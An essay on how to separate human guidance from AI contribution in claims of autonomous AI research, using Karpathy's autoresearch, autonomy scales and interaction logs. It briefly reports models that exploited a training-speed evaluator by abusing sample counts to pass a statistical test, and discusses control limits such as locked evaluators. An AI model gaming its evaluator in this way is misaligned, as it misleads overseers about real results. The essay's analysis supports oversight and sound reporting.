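# Separating human guidance from AI contribution in claims of autonomous improvement

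## What a claim of autonomous improvement says, and where people enter the process

A claim of autonomous improvement is a report that an AI system made some piece of software, often another AI model, work better with little or no help from people. Such claims draw attention because of an idea the statistician Irving John Good put forward in 1965, that a machine clever enough to redesign itself could build a better version, which would be better at redesign in turn, and so on. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* retells Good's argument and quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that by October 2025 the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy," but not self-improving AI.

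People take part in nearly every result presented as autonomous improvement. They pick the problem, write the scoring rule, give hints and decide which run to publish. Most of that is ordinary research practice, but anyone who wants to know what the AI system can do has to separate its contribution from theirs. This can go wrong when an announcement leaves out human help or when a person takes credit for the system's work.

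### The autoresearch program

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released a small program called autoresearch. According to its documentation, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), three files matter. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and scoring code, and stays fixed. `train.py` contains a small language model and its training procedure, and is the only file the AI edits. The human writes `program.md`, a page of plain-text instructions for the AI.

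The user opens a coding assistant such as Claude or Codex in the folder and asks it to begin. The assistant changes something in `train.py`, perhaps the size of the network or the learning rate, and trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor. Then it checks the validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not see in training. A lower score is better. If the score improved, the assistant keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the earlier version and tries something else. Karpathy puts the pace at about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

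An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. In this example, it is Claude or Codex working with a code editor and a command line. The scaffold is the program around the model, meaning its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. The evaluator is the test or scoring rule that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. The operator is the person who sets up, prompts, corrects or restarts the agent, or selects from its work.

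Even in this small program, the evaluation depends partly on the agent's own judgement as well as on the score from Karpathy's code. According to a guide from the software vendor Verdent, the instructions tell the agent to reject changes that add ugly code for a tiny gain and to welcome deletions that don't worsen the score.

Autoresearch runs as a closed loop, a process in which results feed the next step without a person passing them along. Closed loops differ in how much of the work the agent does. In the original program, as *ConflictGuide* (2026) describes it, the agent edits the code, launches the training, interprets the output and decides what to keep. *ConflictGuide* rebuilt the program, still as a closed loop, so that the agent only proposes edits and a protected controller does everything else, which stops the agent from altering the task or its own budget. *Goal-Persistent Coding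 Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) argues that in autoresearch and similar systems, a purpose-built scaffold can make an agent more reliable but also makes it hard to tell the scaffold's contribution from the agent's ability.

Self-improvement is a narrower term. It means a change that an AI system makes to itself, its scaffold or its successor that raises measured performance. Autoresearch does not quite qualify because, as Kahn (2026) notes in *The Karpathy Loop*, the agent tunes a different, much smaller model and does not change its own training. *TDAD* (2026) comes closer because a Claude agent changed part of the scaffold for agents of the same general kind. Its developers used Karpathy's loop to improve a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking working code, and the Claude agent rewrote the tool's source files, including the instructions that coding agents read.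 Over 15 rounds, the share of test problems solved rose from 12% to 60%, and the most useful single change cut the instructions from 107 lines to 20. Each round used only 5 to 25 problems, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Nine points where a person acts

Karpathy's best-known result came from a private version of autoresearch, not the one he released. Kahn reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* lists some of them from Karpathy's post: adding a missing scaling factor to the attention mechanism, regularizing one set of embeddings, widening the attention window, and correcting optimizer settings. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, but the changes also helped a 24-layer model, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours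 to 1.80 on eight processors. *Leaderboard*, the project's record of its best times, dates this result to 9 March 2026 and attributes every improvement in that version to "fully autonomous 'research'" (the inner quotation marks are Karpathy's).

People can take part in this kind of work at nine points: choosing the goal, writing the evaluator, building the scaffold, writing the instructions, intervening, stopping the work, selecting results, checking them and writing them up. Karpathy was involved in most of these.

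Andrej Karpathy chose the goal for his AI agent, which was to compete in the public contest for the fastest time to GPT-2 quality using *nanochat*, his program for training small chat models cheaply. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, regards the need for people to choose the target as a general limit of current systems. He told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

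Karpathy also supplied the evaluator for autoresearch, and its details steer the search. A five-minute limit makes experiments comparable with each other, but it rewards whatever helps early in training on that particular hardware. In the Hacker News discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), one commenter worried about changes that look good after five minutes but hold the model back later. Operators also fix evaluators after seeing agents exploit them. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gave 18 models a similar training-speed task, with 153 runs in all. Models in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test, so the company fixed the number of confirming runs at eight and set a stricter threshold. The scoring rule may therefore contain weeks of human correction before a run like this starts.

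Karpathy also built the scaffold and deliberately kept it narrow, giving the agent one file to edit and one number to lower. It is less clear how much of the instructions to credit to him. In his launch post, which Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, he says the human iterates on the prompt and the agent iterates on the code. But he also described the prompt file, `program.md`, as "90% AI written", so counting the whole file as human work would understate the AI's contribution.

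An intervention is anything an operator does after the run begins that could change its outcome. Autoresearch is designed to make interventions unnecessary. Its instructions tell the agent never to stop and not to ask whether it should continue, since the human might be asleep. *Leaderboard* mentions no interventions in the private run, which is weaker evidence than a log showing none. Other claims state their limits more carefully. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), for example, reports research "without human intervention inside the search loop", which does not rule out intervention outside it. When an agent is told never to stop, someone else has to end the run, and that person decides how many attempts the agent gets and on what result it finishes.

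The phrase "fully autonomous" is least accurate for the steps after the run. Karpathy selected which results to show. The chart he published with the public version shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes, and another from a larger set-up shows 276 experiments and 29 kept changes. Someone also had to transfer the changes from the 12-layer model to the 24-layer one, so the search ran on its own, but getting from the search to the record required a person.

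Karpathy then checked the result, and the check affected the headline number. Because training is slightly random, he trained the improved model five times. Its average on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests, was 0.2690, well above GPT-2's 0.2565. The previous record was only just above GPT-2, at 0.2571. Karpathy used the larger margin to shorten training by lowering the amount of training data per model parameter from 9.5 to 8.7, or about 8%. If training time scales with the amount of data, this reduction accounted for roughly three quarters of the saved time. The agent's changes made it possible, but Karpathy decided to make it and chose its size.

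The last point where people enter the process is the write-up, which is often written by someone other than the operator. *Leaderboard* mentions the private version, the five repeat runs and the shortened training. *The Loop Is Closing* (2026), a blog post on recursive self-improvement, credits the same gain to the public 630-line script and calls the gain "discovered entirely by machine."

### Three questions inside the word "credit"

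Arguments over who gets the credit for such a result tend to mix three questions: who caused it, who deserves recognition for it, and who answers for its errors. The record just before the agent's shows why recognition and cause need separate answers. Switching to a different training dataset cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a larger reduction than the agent's. Karpathy had tried to replace the dataset many times and had always got worse results. A user called ddudek found one that worked and reported it, and Karpathy followed up. The leaderboard recognizes both by name, but this doesn't show how much of the gain would have happened without either of them.

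Responsibility for a change's errors can fall on someone who had little to do with finding it. The *nanochat* project asks contributors to declare any part of their code that had a substantial contribution from a language model and that they did not write or do not fully understand. This disclosure helps a maintainer judge how far the contributor can vouch for the code. If one of the agent's 20 changes turns out to harm models of another size, users will complain to Karpathy because he merged it.

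Separating human guidance from AI contribution is mainly about the first question, cause, and answering it requires deciding which influences count. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter praised an agent for testing ideas on the slower of its two types of processor and confirming the winners on the faster one. The commenter wrote that this strategy emerged entirely on its own. A second commenter objected that research papers in the agent's training data must have described the technique. A third pointed out that the experiment's configuration file named both processor types.

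Only the third objection concerns the operator. If every text a model learned from counts as human guidance, no language model has ever done anything autonomously, and the word "autonomous" can't distinguish one run from another. It is more useful to count only guidance from the people who set up, ran and reported the work in question. What the model knew beforehand affects how original the result is, which is worth asking about separately.

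### Untouched and unneeded

"No human touched the run" describes what happened, whereas "no human was needed" is a claim about what would have happened without the person. Neither implies the other, though readers very easily infer the second from the first.

Karpathy's next round of autoresearch brought the time down again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He explained in the same thread that he had first edited `program.md` to tell the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent did a lot of tuning, but it also added new architecture, including two components called the smear gate and the backout skip connection, which helped. Without more specific instructions, he wrote, the agent seemed to default to something like tuning numerical settings. If nobody intervened between launch and finish, the count of interventions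 would be zero, even though the most interesting part of the result traces back to one sentence from an expert who knew which project to point it to. Karpathy's remark suggests that the agent would not have found those components without the sentence, but only a run with the sentence removed could show whether that is true.

Conversely, a person can intervene in ways that a simple program could replace. Karpathy ran the five confirming trainings himself and picked 8.7 by hand, remarking that 8.6 might have worked too. A short script could run the same command five times and search for the lowest value that still passes. In Prime Intellect's set-up, the agent launches its own eight confirming runs and a fixed program accepts or rejects the claim. An operator who types "yes, continue" when an agent stops to ask is also intervening, but a timer could send the same reply.

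The test also applies to the agent. Several critics said that most of what autoresearch found amounted to better numerical settings, and one argued that Bayesian optimization, a standard automatic search method, would have found the vast majority of the changes much faster. Karpathy replied that the agent learns as it goes and can rewrite the code arbitrarily, which older methods cannot. The second round supports him, but the first is more favorable to the critics, and part of its result perhaps required neither the human nor the language model.

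### What depends on the answer

The 11% speed-up supports quite different forecasts depending on whether the agent could repeat it without its operator. If it could, the pace of such improvements depends largely on computing power, since a laboratory can run as many copies as it can pay for. If every worthwhile round needs somebody with Karpathy's knowledge to pick the right source and judge the results, the pace depends on how many such people there are, and extra machines add much less. Karpathy expects the first, writing that all the leading laboratories will do this with swarms of agents, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges." Yang doubts that people are optional yet, arguing that AI is still poor at judging its own results. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whose start-up is trying to build self-improving systems, told Schlak there was about a 10% chance that this will happen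 within two years and a 50% chance within five.

Prime Intellect's runs offer some evidence for Karpathy's view, at least on tasks with a clear score. Its agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up other people's tricks, yet the best run closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. People also played a part in selection by starting several copies of most runs and continuing the most promising after a day, though this step would be easy to automate.

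Safety decisions also depend on whether the work stalls without an operator. If it does, the operator already serves as a checkpoint, because a person who has to act can also refuse to. If it doesn't, the laboratory needs limits that hold with nobody present, such as a locked evaluator, a cap on computing power, and no route to the internet. A laboratory that overstates its agents' independence will mostly waste money and alarm people. Understating it seems to me a worse kind of mistake, though it is less common in press releases. Managers who believe their staff are still directing the work, because staff still press the buttons, will leave out the limits that are needed when pressing the buttons no longer makes a difference.

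## Stating the claim stage by stage with autonomy levels

"The agent did it autonomously" is hard to test because "it" can mean anything from one overnight search to a whole project. A defender can point to the hours when the agent ran without human input, while a critic can point to the person who picked the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes this stalemate in mathematics, where a skeptic can still maintain that humans made all the earlier computer discoveries, using AI as a tool, because people supervised them.

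A testable claim lists the stages of the work and gives each one its own autonomy level, a grade on a stated scale for how much of a task the AI did without people. The nine points where a person acts make a reasonable first list, but some need splitting. For example, "writing the evaluator" covers both deciding what counts as better and coding the test, which an agent often does after a person has made that decision.

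### Four scales

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates individual tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs, and the research group's proposal does the same for AI research in much finer detail, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. It splits a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times, which is also a good rule for choosing stages. The three researchers who wrote it call their ratings "quite subjective." 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that Anthropic now grades its own research on this scale, under the labels AL0 to AL5, and concedes that the line between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement.

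King (2026) grades whole systems in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Ross King helped build Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. His levels also run from 0 to 5, but the same number can mean something quite different.

| Level | Epoch AI: how much of a task AI does | King: how much of the scientific process runs without people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No use of AI, or AI adds nothing | Only the calculations, searches or transformations that a person requests |
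| 1 | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | One bounded task, such as analyzing data |
| 2 | Meaningful speed-ups on parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything | Several linked tasks, with people repeatedly selecting, approving or carrying information across |
| 3 | Large chunks under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces | A full cycle of choosing, running and analyzing experiments, within a question and a set of actions that people fixed |
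| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves | Subsidiary questions, experiments and reports of the system's own, within a broad domain that people chose |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | Finding important problems, inventing concepts and methods, and running long programs of research |

Epoch's ratings measure how much of a given task people still do. King's upper levels depend on how much people decided beforehand. A system that works for a month without interruption stays at King's Level 3 if a person set the question and the permitted actions.

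*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and uses a third criterion, who validates the improvement, to distinguish three degrees of loop closure. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers belong in the human-on-the-loop group.

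Chen and colleagues define "closed loop" more strictly than the ordinary usage, which includes Karpathy's autoresearch. Karpathy checked the improved model himself and decided what to merge, so by their definition the project as a whole would have a human on the loop. They also point out that their scale takes the objective as given. A system could reach full closure on a goal that a person wrote, and its grade would not show this.

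The fourth scale grades results. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. They give each result a letter for who supplied the mathematics and a number for its significance:

- H means that humans produced the core content and AI made at most minor contributions, C that both contributed something essential, and A that AI produced the core content without essential human intervention.
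- 0 is the level of an Olympiad problem or a student exercise. 1 is new but too slight for a research paper, 2 is publishable in a reputable journal, 3 belongs in one of the top five general journals, and 4 is a once-in-a-generation breakthrough.

They graded their own work this way, and nothing got more than a 2. A paper calculating "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry, got A2. Two collaborations got C2, and two papers in which Aletheia improved part of a human proof got H2. Aletheia's solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős got A0 or A1.

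Feng and colleagues also propose a "human-AI interaction card", which lists in order what people asked and what the AI returned, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The eigenweights card has three exchanges. A mathematician asked for the constants for one family of groups, Aletheia found them, and the mathematician then asked for two more families. The card for a paper that grew out of Erdős problem 1051 records more human work. After Aletheia solved the original problem, the mathematicians proved a generalization and asked for a more interesting one. Gemini Deep Think, a related Google model, proposed one with only informal reasoning. The mathematicians then generalized the theorem again and proved it rigorously.

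A card lets readers check the letter grade, but it is still a summary. When the team later tried to repeat the work behind the Erdős card with another agent, they found the original exchange "too messy to replicate exactly".

"Level 4 autonomy" is even less informative when the writer does not name the scale, because scales define the level differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), Level 4 is the highest level, but a human still provides the research plan, checks the work from time to time and corrects its course. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also stops at Level 4, but reserves it for research in which the AI also has the authority to validate results. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, a Level 4 system plans and executes independently toward objectives that people set, and a Level 5 system also identifies the objectives.

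### One project on two scales

Suppose an engineer wants a phone's dictation app to respond faster. This invented project has six stages, each with a rating on Epoch's scale.

| Stage | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The engineer chose response time as the target, let the error rate rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, and limited the agent to one part of the code | 0 |
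| Writing the test | The agent wrote the timing script under close direction; the engineer made it add long recordings | 3 |
| Searching | Over three days the agent proposed, ran and judged 240 changes without a message from the engineer | 5 |
| Selecting a run | The engineer had started four copies and took the fastest result | 0 |
| Checking | The agent repeated the test on fresh recordings; the engineer read every edit and removed one that failed on older phones | 2 |
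| Writing up | The agent drafted the release note from a one-line request; the engineer corrected a figure and approved it | 4 |

On King's scale the project is at Level 3, because the agent ran a full cycle of experiments but the engineer had set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits. The two scales differ most on the three-day search. It rates 5 on Epoch's scale because nobody helped with it, but it can't raise the project above Level 3 on King's scale because the agent never chose a question.

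The two scales can even rank projects in opposite orders, as the engineer's next project shows. The engineer asks the agent to make the app work better for people with strong accents, and sets a budget and a weekly review. The agent decides which accents to study, designs the experiments and writes the report. The engineer redirects it twice and approves the final version. On Epoch's scale this is a 4, below the search in the first project, because a person redirected the agent. On King's scale it is also a 4, but above the first project, because the agent formed its own questions within a broad domain. Which project was "more autonomous" depends on whether freedom from interruption or freedom to choose the question matters more.

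### How grades mislead

A single grade can hide which stage people controlled. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open in a public database, and it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Of the 200 that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and another 50 were technically valid but missed what Erdős had meant. Only 13 answered the intended question, and some of those repeated or cited solutions already in the literature. The new solutions earned an A because people had only corrected minor inaccuracies in them, which is fair under a definition that covers the mathematical content. But Aletheia's own checking had let through at least 187 answers that were wrong or beside the point, and a reader who saw only the A could easily conclude that it can be trusted to solve open problems unattended. A profile would give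 an A for writing the proofs and an H for finding the good ones.

The letter C has a similar weakness. In one of the C2 papers, Aletheia provided the overall strategy and the mathematicians worked out the proof, which reverses the usual division of labor. The paper would have received the same grade if the mathematicians had devised the strategy and Aletheia had filled in the details.

Autonomy levels also mix initiative with skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability. An operator can leave a weak agent alone all night or make a strong one ask permission before every step. King agrees and wants researchers to report capability, reliability and scientific significance separately from autonomy. He writes that a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work, yet his definition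 of Level 5 requires a system that can identify important problems, which takes considerable skill.

Epoch's ratings have the same problem at the lower end, where usefulness is part of the grade because a 2 requires "meaningful speed ups". At the upper end, a task can move from 3 to 4 because the model got better or because a busy manager stopped checking its work. The rating alone doesn't show which happened, and the two causes have very different implications for safety. A report can separate them by listing, beside the level, how many unattended runs the operator started and how many produced something usable.

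Graders will also disagree at the boundaries between grades. In the dictation project, a second grader might give the checking stage a 3 instead of a 2 because they consider the repeat test a large part of the work. Feng and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea although the AI contributes no mathematics. They would grade the result H even if the research might never have happened without the AI, so an H does not mean that the AI made no difference.

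One of the team's own H2 grades is also debatable. The paper concerns the running time of algorithms for a class of decision problems, and Aletheia found a better bound than any of the mathematicians or other AI systems that had tried. The team chose H because the AI's contribution was a small part of the paper and, in the team's view, the human authors could have made it themselves. They may be right, but the human authors' earlier attempts had produced a weaker bound, and a grader who gave that more weight could reasonably choose C.

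Using one grader hides such disagreements without resolving them. Chen and colleagues had a single annotator do the classification, but they published every assignment so that others could dispute it. A single project can easily improve on this by having two people grade the stages independently, using the same log. Where their grades differ, the report can give both and explain the difference in a sentence.

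### A headline level or a profile

There is a good case for a single level. King wants the field to describe its progress in one framework instead of several overlapping ones. A shared scale would make it harder for a group to pick whichever scale makes its system look best. Epoch AI hopes that a better version of its ratings could become a trend line for forecasting, and one number is much easier to extrapolate than sixty. Feng and colleagues kept to three letters because coarse grades leave less to argue about. Researchers may also prefer to choose a single level themselves, because journalists will reduce a long profile to one word anyway.

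A profile is useful because autonomy varies within a project. In *ZGCM-1*, contributors placed operational tasks such as experimentation and deployment at Level 4, and the design of architectures and learning algorithms at Level 2. *ZGCM-1* concludes that a level for each task describes the work better than one level for the whole. A single rating of Level 3 would have been wrong for both kinds of task. It would also have hidden the fact that people still did most of the design, which is the most useful finding for forecasting self-improvement.

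The profile should come first, because a headline can be derived from a profile but not the reverse. Arithmetic doesn't produce a good headline. The six ratings in the dictation project average 2.3, but they are ranks, not amounts, and the average matches none of the stages. Taking the lowest rating would give almost every project a 0, since a person nearly always chooses the goal. A headline in words works better, as long as it names the stage the agent carried out and the stages people controlled.

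For the dictation project, the claim could read: "In the published run, the agent proposed, ran and judged 240 changes with no input from the engineer (Epoch 5). The engineer set the goal and picked this run from four (Epoch 0)." The first sentence would be false if the engineer sent even one message during those three days, and the second would be false if there was a fifth run.

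## Recording what people do while the agent works

The dictation engineer could claim three days "with no input" only because someone had kept a record of human input. Interaction cards like those of Feng and colleagues summarize such a record for readers. Each card has to be based on a provenance record, a log of which person or agent made each decision and when.

Memory is a poor substitute for a record made during the work. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) traced how people and language models had shaped the goals of their joint work in 638 logs. They also ran a user study in which participants saw this kind of analysis of their own sessions. Afterwards, participants' views of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale.

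### Keeping the log

Before the agent starts, the operator copies the code, data, evaluator, scaffold and instructions into a folder that nobody will edit, and records the model's exact version and settings. The operator also computes a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Sending the hash to a colleague on launch day shows that the files existed by then.

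Once the run starts, software should save every message, tool call and result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that does this for coding agents. The tool also marks whether the person or the agent wrote each line of the finished code, which is useful but doesn't capture the person's advice. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. Even in those sessions, the most common kind of user, at 36.7%, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps correcting the agent while holding to a fixed goal.

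The log has to include failures. If the operator numbers each run at launch, before the outcome is known, a gap in the numbering will show that a run is missing. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much unrecorded failures could lower the average success score in their own data. The recorded sessions averaged 73.2 out of 100, as rated by a language model. If developers had abandoned a tenth of all sessions without leaving a record, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. With three tenths, it would be 51.2. The log also has to include each restart and the reason for it, because an operator who restarts a stuck agent has judged that it was stuck.

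The log should also record who or what controlled each action. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct several years of work from about 118,000 records saved by one scanning probe microscope. Half of the measuring time fell outside 8:00 to 18:00, so the microscope often ran unattended, but the files did not show whether a person, a script or an agent was in control. The team had to guess from the timing of the measurements, since machines work at a more regular pace than people. In their words, the archive preserves "the action and its outcome, and not the judgement between them." They recommend logging failed and aborted actions as well as successful ones, and asking people for reasons only at consequential choices, since nobody will explain every small adjustment.

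Advice given outside the chat is the hardest part to capture. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents for computational materials science. People may influence the agents only by adding a guidance message or by approving or rejecting a proposal, and may not edit files or steer the agents off the record. Where such a rule is impractical, the operator can keep a plain text file beside the transcript and add a dated line whenever somebody changes a file by hand or a conversation with a colleague changes the next instruction.

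### Six kinds of intervention

A complete log is too long to read, so somebody has to label what people did. Six codes cover most of it.

| Code | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Lets a step that the agent proposed go ahead, and adds nothing | "Yes, run it." |
| Relayed error message | Passes on output that the agent could not see | A pasted warning that the disk is full |
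| Clarified goal | Explains what result is wanted or which trade-offs are acceptable | "Speed matters more than memory." |
| Correction | Points out a mistake without naming a remedy | "Those two tests used different recordings." |
| Hint | Names a method, or a place to look, that the agent had not raised | "Try averaging the last few versions." |
| Takeover | Does part of the agent's work | The operator rewrites a function by hand |

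The coder should classify each message by what it does, whatever its grammar. "Have you looked at how the microphone handles loud sounds?" is a hint in the form of a question. "Yes, and add some street noise while you're at it" is both an approval and a hint, so it gets both codes. Choosing between two plans the agent has offered is more than an approval, because a script that always answers yes could not make that choice. The coder should record the choice and code it as a clarified goal if it settles what the project is for.

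It also helps to note what triggered each intervention and which change followed from it. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2026 study of software engineering students, similarly codes the trigger, the student's reason, the type of intervention and how the student carried it out. It has a separate code for cases where the student's account identifies no particular fault in the AI's output.

### Forty messages

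Suppose the dictation engineer now wants fewer mistakes on recordings from noisy places, and a 20-hour run lowers the share of wrong words from 14.0% to 10.0%. The engineer sends 40 messages during the run, and the log links each change the agent kept to the message that prompted it, if any.

| Code | Messages | Engineer's minutes | Percentage points gained from linked changes |
|---|---|---|---|
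| Approval | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Relayed error message | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Clarified goal | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Correction | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Hint | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Takeover | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| No message | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | 40 | 75 | 4.0 |

Each of the three hints took a minute. In message 9 the engineer suggested mixing street noise into the training recordings, which added 2.2 points. In message 22 the engineer pointed out that phone microphones distort loud sounds and suggested distorting some of the training audio in the same way, which added 0.9 points. The suggestion in message 31, to average the last few saved versions of the model, added 0.4 points. The takeover consisted of moving the recordings to a larger disk.

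The engineer was busy for 75 minutes of the 20-hour run, or 6% of the time, so the run was nearly autonomous when measured by hours. The engineer spent more than half of those minutes on the disk. The agent looks closely supervised when measured by messages, but a script could have sent the 30 approvals, and the agent could have read the three error messages itself if it had had access to them. Neither measure identifies the three minutes that account for 88% of the improvement.

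Some published measures would miss the hints. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people intervene, how many steps they take per agent step, how far into the task they intervene, and whether they then hand control back. These measures are sensible for a browsing assistant, but the paper treats an intervention as a stretch of steps in which the person has control. By that definition, this log would contain only one intervention, the one involving the disk.

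The links show which advice the agent used, though not whether it would have got there alone.

Fei and colleagues describe a real case on a similar scale, in which MatHarness spent several weeks studying how molecules on the surface of a copper-zinc alloy draw zinc to the surface or drive it away. It made 13,679 tool calls, and people intervened 16 times. Nine of the interventions were approvals, and the list describes each one, which is good practice because approvals vary so much. In one, a person accepted 29 of the 50 main simulations although they had not met the strict test for being finished. That decision mattered far more than a typical click on "allow". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts to them.

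The most important entry on Fei and colleagues' list may be a person's decision to treat any energy shift above 0.5 electronvolts as a sign that the simulated surface had collapsed into a different shape. This rule removed 8 of 25 data points. Of the remaining 17, 14 support the main finding that most of the molecules drive zinc below the surface. The rule may well be right, but it makes the evidence for that finding depend partly on a human choice.

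Fei and colleagues separate one-time fixes, which they turned into reusable instructions for the agents, from oversight that every run needs. The energy rule and three technical corrections were one-time fixes, and the other 12 interventions were recurring oversight. They argue that only the recurring oversight measures the system's continuing autonomy. That is reasonable for predicting how much human help the next project will need, although a single run can't show whether the one-time fixes carry over to another. A claim about this run has to count all 16 interventions.

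### Three experiments with an X-ray beam

A much larger log comes from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents run a beamline, a station that directs an intense X-ray beam at a sample. The samples were films of nanoparticles packed in regular patterns. A lead agent took requests from one scientist and passed work to four specialist agents. One ran the instrument, one analyzed the scattered X-rays, one set up the statistical model that chose the next spot to measure, and one drew live plots and wrote reports. Measuring, analyzing and choosing formed a closed loop, but the scientist kept changing its goal. The goal was to find the strongest signal from one kind of packing in the first experiment, to trace the edge of a region in the second, and to map the directions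 in which two kinds of packing lay in the third. The three sessions totaled more than 50 active hours.

The team kept all 4,794 messages between the scientist and the agents and among the agents. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the one that ran the experiments, labeled each message as an idea, decision, finding, error correction, question, status report or other, without seeing who had sent it. A decision means committing to an action, putting it off or deciding against it. The model then listed the separate contributions inside the messages in two passes. A contribution found in only one pass was kept only if two of three further checks confirmed it. The model also linked ideas to the decisions that adopted them, to the resulting code edits and to the findings these produced. Each link also needed two votes out of three.

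| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,362 | 1,881 | 1,551 |
| Scientist's share of messages | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Scientist's share of text | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Scientist's share of ideas | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| Scientist's share of decisions | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Scientist's share of errors caught | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Decisions by anyone that drew on another participant's input | 52% | 44% | 49% |

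The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made about a third of the decisions. Between 48% and 61% of the scientist's ideas led to a code edit, compared with 36% to 45% of the lead agent's. In the second experiment, the scientist remarked in one sentence that one measurement seemed to have an extra peak. This remark would count as a hint in the six-code scheme. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, but a plot of that measurement over its neighbors showed roughly where it was. The peak became the signal that guided the search for the region's edge.

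Who appears to have contributed more ideas can depend on whether messages or individual ideas are counted. In the third experiment, the scientist wrote 58% of the messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea, and the lead agent wrote 37%. Because one message can contain several ideas, counting them individually reverses the order, with 56% from the lead agent and 21% from the scientist. The lead agent wrote only 42 such messages but proposed 283 ideas.

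Crediting the scientist with a third of the decisions may also understate the agents' contribution, since proposing options is a contribution as well as choosing among them. Between 52% and 62% of the scientist's decisions built on something another participant had contributed, usually an idea from the lead agent.

The person's share of all decisions also depends on how many small ones the count includes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions, about what to do, from execution decisions, about how to do it. Across roughly 400,000 coding sessions, a classifier attributed about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions to people. At those rates, in a session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, the person would make 15 of the 50, or 30%. If the classifier listed twice as many execution decisions for the same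 session, the person's share would fall to 26%. Luthra and colleagues do sort contributions into operational, methodological and scientific ones. Methodological and scientific contributions together rose from 46% of the total in the first experiment to 61% in the third, as the team spent less effort on setup.

Their audit doesn't show whether the agents needed the scientist, because nobody repeated a session without one. The lead agent might have made many of the same decisions unprompted. The audit also doesn't weight decisions by importance. The agent that ran the instrument asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly, and approving that would presumably count as much as setting a new scientific objective.

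Comparisons between the three experiments are also shaky. The scientist's share of errors caught fell to 9% in the second, but the lead agent had a much smaller working memory in that experiment. The software had to condense it 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialist agents corrected many of the lead agent's statements, so the scientist's smaller share may reflect the settings. The record for the first experiment lists the model's reasoning effort as "not logged", so nobody can reproduce that setting exactly. All three experiments involved one scientist at one beamline.

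### Checking the labels

The person who labels the logged messages usually knows what the researchers hope to show, which can bias how they label ambiguous messages. A second person who doesn't know the hypothesis should label the same messages independently, using the same written definitions.

Raw agreement between two coders flatters them when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

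kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

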